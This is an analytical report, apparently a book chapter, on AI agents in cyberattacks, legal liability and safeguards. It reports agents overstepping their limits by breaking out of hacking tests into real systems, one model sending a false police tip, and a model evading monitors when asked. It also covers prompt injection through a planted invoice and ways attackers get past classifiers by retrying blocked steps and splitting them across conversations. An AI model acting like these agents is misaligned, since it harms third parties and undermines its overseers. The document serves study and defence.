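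In one test, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. The model could not reach the invented company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

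In September, Anthropic withdrew its July assessment, which had largely treated all of this as an honest mistake. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with the evidence altered to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

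False belief played a larger part here than at OpenAI. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In a similar hacking test, the UK's AI Security Institute removed one source of confusion by deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

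### Milder cases and the false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

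One case involved no hacking. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent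 fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

A list of forbidden actions protects only against what its writers thought of. The OpenAI agents broke a clear rule, but Haiku 4.5 arguably stayed within its rules when it invented evidence in a murder case. Nobody wanted it to do that, and a person given the same instructions would have known not to.

### From tests to ordinary use

Hugging Face lost credentials, code and private data, much the same things the ShinyHunters affiliates steal. So this kind of harm does not require a malicious user. It is much less clear how likely such harm is at a company like Harrow Freight.

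All the serious break-ins began during hacking tests, in which the agents' job was to break into something and the developers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in its commercial products. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Few customers would also run thousands of agents for days on impossible tasks.

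The published counts can't be turned into a usable rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, and most of those runs may never have had it. In the UK institute's test, where every run had access, the figure was about one in five. Neither figure helps much in estimating the risk from an agent that is fixing Harrow's backups.

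Newer models seem to behave better, though not reliably. When Anthropic recreated a hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so they might be more careful with a real target.

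The October cases are closer to everyday work. Haiku 4.5 was doing simple tasks on web pages, and some of the other actions happened during Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than in tests. The harm was also far smaller, so there is still no public example of an agent on an ordinary office task doing to a company what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But the conditions that led to that attack can also arise outside laboratories. OpenAI accidentally gave its agents impossible tasks, and customers will sometimes do the same.

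## Whether it matters who starts the attack

Suppose AI agents steal Harrow Freight's customer list twice in one year. In March, a criminal directs an agent to steal it. In June, a software company's agent takes it on its own initiative to use as realistic test data, after finding no easier source. The loss is the same both times, but there are reasons for and against treating the two thefts as different kinds of risk.

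### The argument for a separate category

The argument for treating attacks ordered by a user as a separate kind of risk is that a malicious user supplies the harmful goal, chooses the victims, adapts to safeguards, hides the purpose of the requests and has reason to fear punishment.

The goal matters because it determines what would have prevented the attack. If the criminal had lost interest in March, no agent would have attacked Harrow. The software company also gave its agent a goal in June, but the two people would react differently if they watched the attack happen. The criminal would let it continue, and the software company would stop it. The company had asked for a test, and its agent worked out that a break-in would help, much as OpenAI's agents did with ExploitGym. Even if every attack by an agent starts with a human instruction, these two differ in more than the number of steps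 between the instruction and the crime. A workable test is that a person has ordered an attack if they would let it continue after seeing what it was.

People usually choose victims for reasons that outsiders can guess. A European drone maker, for example, has good reason to expect Russian spies. An AI agent acting on its own may attack whoever seems to hold what its task requires, or even, as in one of Anthropic's tests, a firm that happens to share its target's name, which no security team could plan for. Many criminals also aren't selective. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched Android apps for credentials used whatever turned up. But thieves want things they can sell, so a company can judge how attractive it is to them by what its data would sell for. It has no comparable way to judge whether its data will look useful to a stranger's agent.

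A malicious user whose request is refused can rephrase it, open another account or switch to a different company's model, and can remember for months what worked. OpenAI's agents also adapted and shared what they learned, so the company under attack faces an opponent that adapts in either case. But when a model starts the attack, its developer can rerun the events and retrain the attacker, which it can't do with a criminal. Anthropic could rerun its Mythos 5 test with altered evidence to find out what would have made the model stop, and a developer can then train the next model to behave better.

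Whether the user lies about the task makes a larger difference. If the user is honest, a monitoring system can check what the agent does against the instruction. An agent told to repair Harrow's backups, for example, should not be scanning another company's network. But a malicious user may lie in the instruction. GTG-1002's operators said they were testing defences, and nearly everything their agents did was consistent with that story.

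Models may learn to hide things too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out sabotage and evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it could sometimes get past them. This doesn't show that the model tends to evade monitors without being told to, but it means the contrast with human deceivers may not last.

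The threat of punishment can deter attacks that an agent starts as well as attacks that a person orders. Prison doesn't deter an agent, but penalties can deter the company behind it, which can be found and has customers and money to lose. Many of the people who order attacks are out of reach, particularly those who work for a government, so the threat of penalties may well work better on OpenAI than on Midnight Blizzard. But the penalties have to target the decision to attack when a person orders it, and careless testing or supervision when an agent starts it. This difference is a reason to keep the two kinds of attack separate.

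### The argument against

Who started the attack may not matter to Harrow's IT manager on the morning after a theft. Either way, Harrow must replace every password and key that the intruder could have copied, find out what left the network and warn its customers.

The weeks after an attack may differ depending on who started it. ShinyHunters threatens to publish what it steals, while OpenAI's agents had no use for a ransom, and OpenAI could search the agents' files and tell Hugging Face what they had taken. Even if nobody meant harm or wants to sell the stolen credentials, the victim still has reason to stay on guard, because other agents may find and use them, as happened at OpenAI.

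The same capability also makes both kinds of attack possible. A model that cannot find a way into Harrow's server cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. But capability only limits what a model can do, and how often it goes beyond its task can change separately. In Anthropic's recreated hacking test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. That improvement need not make the newer model less useful to a criminal, and could even make it more useful, since GTG-1002's operators lost time checking findings that Claude had exaggerated or invented.

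An agent that robs Harrow for a criminal is misaligned in the same sense as one that escapes from a test, because both act against their developer's intentions. A developer could therefore treat both as a model breaking its rules and train against them together, but the two failures call for opposite attitudes to the user. The agent must disobey its user to prevent an ordered attack, and stay closer to what its user wants to prevent the theft of test data. An agent that cared only about its user's wishes would always rob Harrow for the criminal and never for the software company, which did not want the theft.

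The last argument against the distinction is that defenders often cannot tell who or what started an attack when they most need to act. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement days before OpenAI explained that its models were responsible.

Tracing an agent to a person may become harder as agents multiply. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. About 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly 90 accounts each. An investigator who traces an attack to one of these accounts still has to find the person behind it and learn what they asked the agent to do.

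Providers can eventually determine from their records who started an attack, but this took OpenAI and Hugging Face a week, and Anthropic later had to revise its first account of its own break-ins.

### What computer-crime law requires

The law already treats the two thefts differently, because most hacking offences depend on what a person intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and thereby obtains information. Victims who lose at least $5,000 within a year can also sue, but only over a violation of the Act's criminal provisions. A lack of intent can therefore defeat a lawsuit under the Act as well as a prosecution.

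In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied this wording to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an agent that shops on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had told the company to keep the agent out. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user is the one who gains access, with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never connected to Amazon directly. The court therefore lifted a lower court's temporary ban on the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

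The court did not decide whose permission counts, the account holder's or the website's. It discussed an earlier case in which a company was liable because it kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. A user's consent is therefore not always enough. The court also left open whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself gains access, and whether a victim could sue in tort, the part of civil law that covers negligence and similar wrongs.

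Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes that a person does the accessing, and that the difficulty is working out which person. That should be easier for the attack on Hugging Face than when an agent shops for a customer, because OpenAI started the agents on its own systems with no outside customer involved. The CFAA's word "whoever" includes companies, but intent would be harder to prove.

Former Justice Department officials interviewed for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) emphasize different points. Kiran Raj, a specialist in cybersecurity law, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies meant to do this, and hard to attribute an agent's intention to them. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

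OpenAI's June warnings raise the question of whether it was reckless, meaning that it ignored a risk it knew about. Its staff had seen agents scanning the internal network and let the test continue. But most American criminal laws require a person to act knowingly, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains as being aware of the facts that make the conduct a crime. Staff could have known that agents were misbehaving inside the company without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face. The CFAA does have an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to someone who intentionally gained access.

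Some people compare the case with that of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted Morris under the CFAA, even though he had misjudged how fast the program would spread and did that much damage by accident. The comparison fails mainly because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. Techdirt adds that the agents did less real damage.

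Prosecutors have shown little interest in testing the law. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes, a description that does not fit OpenAI or Anthropic. By then, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents. In *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Mills (2026) reported on October 13 that prosecutors had still not filed criminal charges over OpenAI's agents, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

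British law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before anyone had such agents in mind. The firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious cyber harm.

American lawmakers have proposed two ways to fill the gap. According to Mills, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Hawley and Dick Durbin have also introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products so that victims could sue the companies that make them (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

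Product liability seems the better fit for an attack that nobody wanted. It can make a developer pay for an unsafe product without treating the developer as someone who intended a break-in. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. A criminal law for operators, on the other hand, could cover ordinary users. Harrow operates an agent too, and the appeals court was reluctant to read the CFAA in a way that might make such users criminals.

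### Five cases near the line

Harrow's two thefts are easy to classify. Others are not, and they show where the distinction breaks down.

**A vague criminal goal.** If a man tells an agent to make money from stolen passwords, and the agent picks Harrow, a company he has never heard of, he has still ordered the attack, because he wanted somebody robbed and would let the robbery continue. The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not require an intruder to know whose computer it is. But Harrow cannot predict the attack from the man's interests, since the agent chose the victim.

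The case is harder if he asks the agent only to earn $10,000 by Friday and says he doesn't care how, because the answer then depends on what he had in mind. If he expects it to sell furniture online and it steals the money instead, the theft starts with the agent. If he strongly suspects that it will steal and takes care not to find out, he looks much more like a criminal.

**An ordered attack that spreads.** A saboteur sends an agent to disable Harrow's servers. The agent follows a connection to a hospital that Harrow supplies and shuts down systems there too, which the saboteur did not want. The operation therefore involves both misuse, in the ordered attack on Harrow, and misalignment, in the attack on the hospital. The misalignment hardly excuses the saboteur, who released the agent deliberately, as Morris released his program.

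Malware spread beyond its intended targets long before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, reached computers in several other countries. An agent could go further by choosing new targets and methods. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that if the saboteur works for a government, that government remains legally responsible, but that other countries will find it harder to prove what it ordered.

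Harrow hires a penetration tester to attack its website. The tester's agent finds that the website depends on a supplier's server and breaks into that too, although it is outside the agreed scope. Harrow can't give permission to attack a computer it doesn't own, so the intrusion is unauthorised even though everyone involved is honest. It is agent-initiated because the tester would have stopped it, given the chance.

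If the tester notices what the agent is doing and lets it carry on, the tester then knows the relevant facts and becomes responsible for the attack. The agent's beliefs matter less in law than they do to the developer. Techdirt defends Anthropic's models, arguing that they had been told everything around them was simulated. The later reruns weaken that defence, because Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence of a real target was clearer.

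An employee at Harrow asks the company's agent to summarize some invoices. An outsider has planted an instruction in one of them, which hijacks the agent and makes it send the customer list to a stranger. The employee intended nothing wrong, but the outsider wanted the theft, so for the purpose of blame this is an attack the outsider ordered. California's computer-crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer, and this wording suits someone who works through another person's agent.

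For prevention, the case looks more like a malfunction. The outsider may have no account with the model's provider, so the provider has nobody to refuse or ban. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the danger as more about steering a trusted system in the wrong direction than about breaking in. The agent already had permission to read Harrow's files, so defences at the edge of the network may detect nothing unusual.

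An agent may attack a third party to finish a harmless task, as the software company's agent did in June when it took Harrow's data for a test. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes in a client advisory that such an agent need not have malicious intent and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. This is the clearest example of an attack started by an agent, and the one in which blame is hardest to assign.

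The software company chose the task and gave the agent its access. The developer trained the model and may have trained in the tendency to cheat. If courts follow the reasoning in the Amazon case, they may look first at the software company, because it was the agent's user. But the software company cannot inspect the model's training and may have had no warning. The developer can often do more to prevent the next attack, which is another argument for letting victims sue over an unsafe product.

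### How institutions draw the line

Some policy researchers now distinguish cases by who is in control instead of where the goal came from. They study what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, systems that could run, without supervision, an operation equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Besides hacking, such a system would have to obtain computers and money, coordinate many copies of itself and avoid being shut down.

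The researchers treat such an agent as a new tool for governments and criminals, and also as a possible threat actor in its own right if its operators lose control. They could lose control because the agent is misaligned, because an enemy tampers with it, or because many agents interact in ways that nobody foresaw. An attack that a person started could therefore continue with no one in charge. Misuse also makes loss of control more likely, because attackers want an agent that defenders cannot find or switch off, and such an agent will be harder for its own operators to stop.

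These researchers suggested in early 2026 that such agents might arrive between 2028 and 2030. The later date came from AISI's cyber tests, in which models could complete tasks that take an expert about 80 minutes. A month of expert work, about 192 hours, is 144 times as long, or just over seven doublings. Models would reach that level in the first half of 2030 at eight months per doubling, or in the first half of 2028 at AISI's revised pace of 4.7 months. Both dates are tentative because they assume a success rate of only 50 percent, and the tests do not cover skills such as evading shutdown for weeks.

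Csernatoni and Pawlak also discuss tools that become "semi-independent threat actors" and ask whether European rules can cope with them. The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It bans a few practices and sets obligations for listed high-risk uses, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, where some of the most powerful attack agents are likely to appear. European certification also checks a product before it goes on sale, but an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, data and instructions it encounters later.

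Csernatoni and Pawlak propose supervising agents while they run, by limiting what they may do, recording their actions and suspending them when their behaviour changes. None of these measures depends on who set the goal. But they shift work from the developer to companies like Harrow, which may have nobody to do it. Csernatoni and Pawlak recognise this problem for hospitals, local authorities and small utilities, and recommend targeted support for them.

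OpenAI names misuse and misalignment together as sources of harmful cyber actions, but handles them somewhat differently. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Its monitoring for misalignment covers every outside customer whose model uses tools, suspicious or not. Even a company that wants to stop every harmful action has to know which kind of failure a test has measured. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is encouraging for Harrow's backup agent, but it does not show how Astra would respond to a criminal with a good cover story.

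### When the distinction is useful

Deterrence depends on who starts the attack, because that determines whom to threaten with penalties. Fines for careless testing would not deter a hacking group like ShinyHunters, and longer prison sentences for hackers would not have strengthened OpenAI's sandbox. Liability also depends on who starts the attack, as long as computer-crime law requires intent. The distinction would matter less under product liability, where a victim could focus on whether the system was unsafe.

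The distinction also helps with threat modelling, which means estimating who might attack and how. Harrow can judge how much it would interest criminals from the value of its data and the weakness of its defences. For attacks that no person orders, it should list the agents that it and its suppliers run, what each can reach, and what each might do if its task proved impossible. A company with nothing worth stealing could be fairly safe from thieves and still have reason to worry about its own agents.

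Evaluators can measure a model's capability without knowing who would start an attack. A model that can get through a simulated network from start to finish has that ability whether a criminal or a badly designed task leads the model to use it. A government could also halt a dangerous model without establishing a motive. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, and would require companies to report incidents.

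Harrow should also respond to an attack without waiting to learn who started it. It should cut the intruder's connection, replace the exposed credentials and preserve its records. If the traffic seems to come from an agent, Harrow should also contact the likely provider early, because the provider may be able to stop the agent and say what the agent took. The user's original instruction will probably be on the provider's servers or in the harness that ran the agent. If nobody has kept it, Harrow may never find out whether the attack was a theft or somebody's badly supervised test.

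## Blocking harmful requests with refusals and classifiers

Providers of commercial AI models have two ways to stop an attack before anything reaches Harrow Freight. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate automated systems that can block requests or outputs they classify as harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has both.

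### The path of a single request

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to break into Harrow's tracking website and copy a customer record as proof. The model may decline because of refusal training, in which a developer gives a model many harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. A model trained this way usually declines harmful requests, but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which the company gave its coding agent 122 requests, ten times each, with no other safeguard running. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, refused 90 percent of the malicious requests and carried out 99.6 percent of the harmless and dual-use ones. The older Mythos Preview had refused 95 percent of the malicious requests but carried out only 91 percent of the others, so the newer model was more useful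 for work like that of Harrow's penetration tester, though also slightly more useful to criminals.

A user with a good cover story can also get past a refusal, as GTG-1002's operators did by claiming to be testing defences. Classifiers add a check that does not depend on whether the model itself refuses. A model processes text by computing lists of numbers, called activations, which reflect what the text is about. A probe, a small program trained to spot patterns in these numbers, screens all of Fable 5's traffic. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. When the probe flags a conversation, a second language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

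To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then had automated attackers look for gaps and trained on their attacks too. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

A conversation can usually continue after a block. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get no automatic transfer by default. Opus 4.8 has looser safeguards, so the person attacking Harrow may still get some help, but they lose the stronger model's skill. In a test that asked for exploits against Firefox, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9 percent. The transfer limits uplift because the attacker gets roughly what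 they could have had by choosing Opus 4.8 in the first place.

The classifiers may also be slow to flag an attempt. When Anthropic ran them during a test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. An agent can do a fair amount of preparation in 27 turns, though the test allowed up to 300.

### What the classifiers should block

Anthropic divides security requests into four categories, according to how much more they offer attackers than defenders.

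| Category | Example | Intended response of Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach from the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Installing patches | Allow |

Requests from Harrow's penetration tester fall into the same category as those from a criminal posing as one. Fable 5 can't check which of them has Harrow's permission, so it blocks both, and the tester has to apply for verified access. Even the prohibited category includes some routine defensive work, such as testing whether security software can be evaded. These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware or hacking.

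Searching for vulnerabilities was the hardest activity to assign a risk level. Anthropic treated it as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if only Fable 5 could. This follows from the idea of uplift, since blocking a search that any rival model can do protects nobody. But the rule is awkward for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

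Classifiers can't draw these lines exactly, so Anthropic has them block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, because a user who tricks the classifier slightly will probably only unlock a request that was harmless anyway.

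Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model. At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, a figure that also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. That is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so people who work in security can expect a much higher rate.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

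A very accurate classifier can still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 990 malicious requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for every malicious one.

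This happens because harmless requests far outnumber malicious ones, and a wider safety margin makes it worse. If the provider widens the margin until the classifier catches 99.9 percent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless ones, it stops 999 malicious requests, nine more than before. But it also blocks 49,950 harmless ones, an increase of 39,960. That is 4,440 more harmless requests blocked for each additional malicious request stopped.

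That trade-off could be worthwhile if the nine requests would have produced new exploits for hospital equipment, but it would make no sense if a free scanner could have done the same work. To decide, the provider needs to know both the classifier's accuracy and how much damage each missed request could do, and it can usually only guess at the damage.

### Ten steps and one jailbreak

The ten missed requests are less alarming if an attack needs many requests to succeed. Suppose a break-in at Harrow takes ten steps, the attacker needs the model's help with all of them, and a single block ends the attempt. If the classifier misses 1 percent of harmful steps and its misses are independent, the chance of getting all ten steps through is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. Even a classifier that missed half of all harmful steps would let through only one such attack in 1,024.

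Attackers can greatly improve these odds if they can retry blocked steps. They then need about 100 tries per step on average, or 1,000 for the whole attack, which a program could make unattended. To stop this, the provider has to notice the long run of blocks. Many attackers also don't need help with every step. A competent intruder may want only the exploit and do the other nine steps by hand or with a weaker model.

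The calculation fails when the steps aren't independent. A way of phrasing requests that gets one step past the classifier may get the next step past it for the same reason. If a single jailbreak works on all ten steps, and the attacker has a one in 100 chance of finding it, the chance of getting the whole attack through is also one in 100.

Testers distinguish narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock most or all harmful security tasks. A narrow jailbreak can still do damage if it unlocks the one step the attacker couldn't do alone, but an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak against other companies.

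Seeing several steps of an attack together can also help classifiers detect it. 10a Labs, a company that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers, found that the classifiers detected not just suspicious words but also the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces appeared together. Attackers can respond by spreading the pieces over separate conversations, which makes the pattern hard to detect for a classifier that reads one conversation at a time.

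### How the safeguards did in tests

In Anthropic's most impressive but least informative result, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when the classifiers were on. Nobody in this test tried to evade the safeguards, so it shows only that the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack.

A tougher internal test used an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could break the task into smaller pieces or rewind the conversation after a block and try something else. According to Anthropic, it succeeded on 73 percent of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57 percent against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, and on 5 percent against Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so Anthropic doesn't consider the 5 percent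 a serious weakness. Opus 4.8, which takes over the requests Fable 5 blocks, was much easier to misuse in this test.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, in a competition run with the security company Gray Swan. The public part received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attempts succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. A private part received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

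These results are weaker evidence than they appear. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers, and only the much smaller private part used Fable 5 itself. Participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind after a block, both of which a serious attacker would do. If Anthropic's estimate of the hours is right, the average public attempt took about 36 seconds, so many can't have been very elaborate.

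Specialists with more time got further. Trajectory Labs built its own harness around Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. The company also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these did not work on other tasks. It spent another five days on a published technique for finding universal jailbreaks and found none, though it got some harmful answers to single questions.

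The UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, which could sometimes take several harmful steps in a row. They could not reliably get an agent to complete a long attack, but they were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

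Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be unbreakable, and says it will quickly fix any universal jailbreak that becomes public. This should deter a thief who can find an easier tool. It offers less protection against a state intelligence service, which can keep a team on the problem for months and has good reason not to publish what it finds.

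OpenAI's figure of 99.79 percent for GPT-6 Astra measures resistance to planted instructions, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist harmful requests from its own user. Such figures also depend heavily on the test. On a Gray Swan benchmark, planted instructions hijacked Mythos 5 in 0.1 percent of single attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts had a 4.8 percent chance of success. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, which used instructions written by professional attackers, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. The safeguards then in use reduced this to 6.5 percent, and an updated set reduced it to zero.

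### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

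Export controls were a strange way to deal with a jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would still have let American criminals exploit the flaw.

*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export Control Directive* (2026) reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later said it had tried the reported tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work.

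The comparison with other models is a strong argument, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that unlocks what Haiku 4.5 already does. The description "routine defensive work" is harder to accept for the demonstration code. In the list of categories it published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that list, the classifiers failed to stop something they were meant to, even if the failure did no harm.

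Anthropic's comparison doesn't address the risk that the jailbreak could be extended, because the tests covered only what the technique had produced so far. The UK institute had needed only about two days to extend its own jailbreak from single answers to several steps by an agent, and in the first days after Amazon's report nobody could be sure that this one couldn't be extended in the same way. A temporary restriction while someone checked would have been reasonable, but shutting off two models worldwide for more than two weeks is harder to defend on the evidence that has come out.

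Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they were right, the department had helped keep a model off the market that was already well protected.

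The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, which Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. It doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against a technique nobody has reported. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

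- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up an expert scores highest. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
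- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a running attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a model write new exploits for many kinds of software, but only with a complicated harness that took weeks to build. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain and breadth, but low on ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If someone then posts the finished harness online, the two low scores jump, even though the model hasn't changed.

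The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak produced one very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

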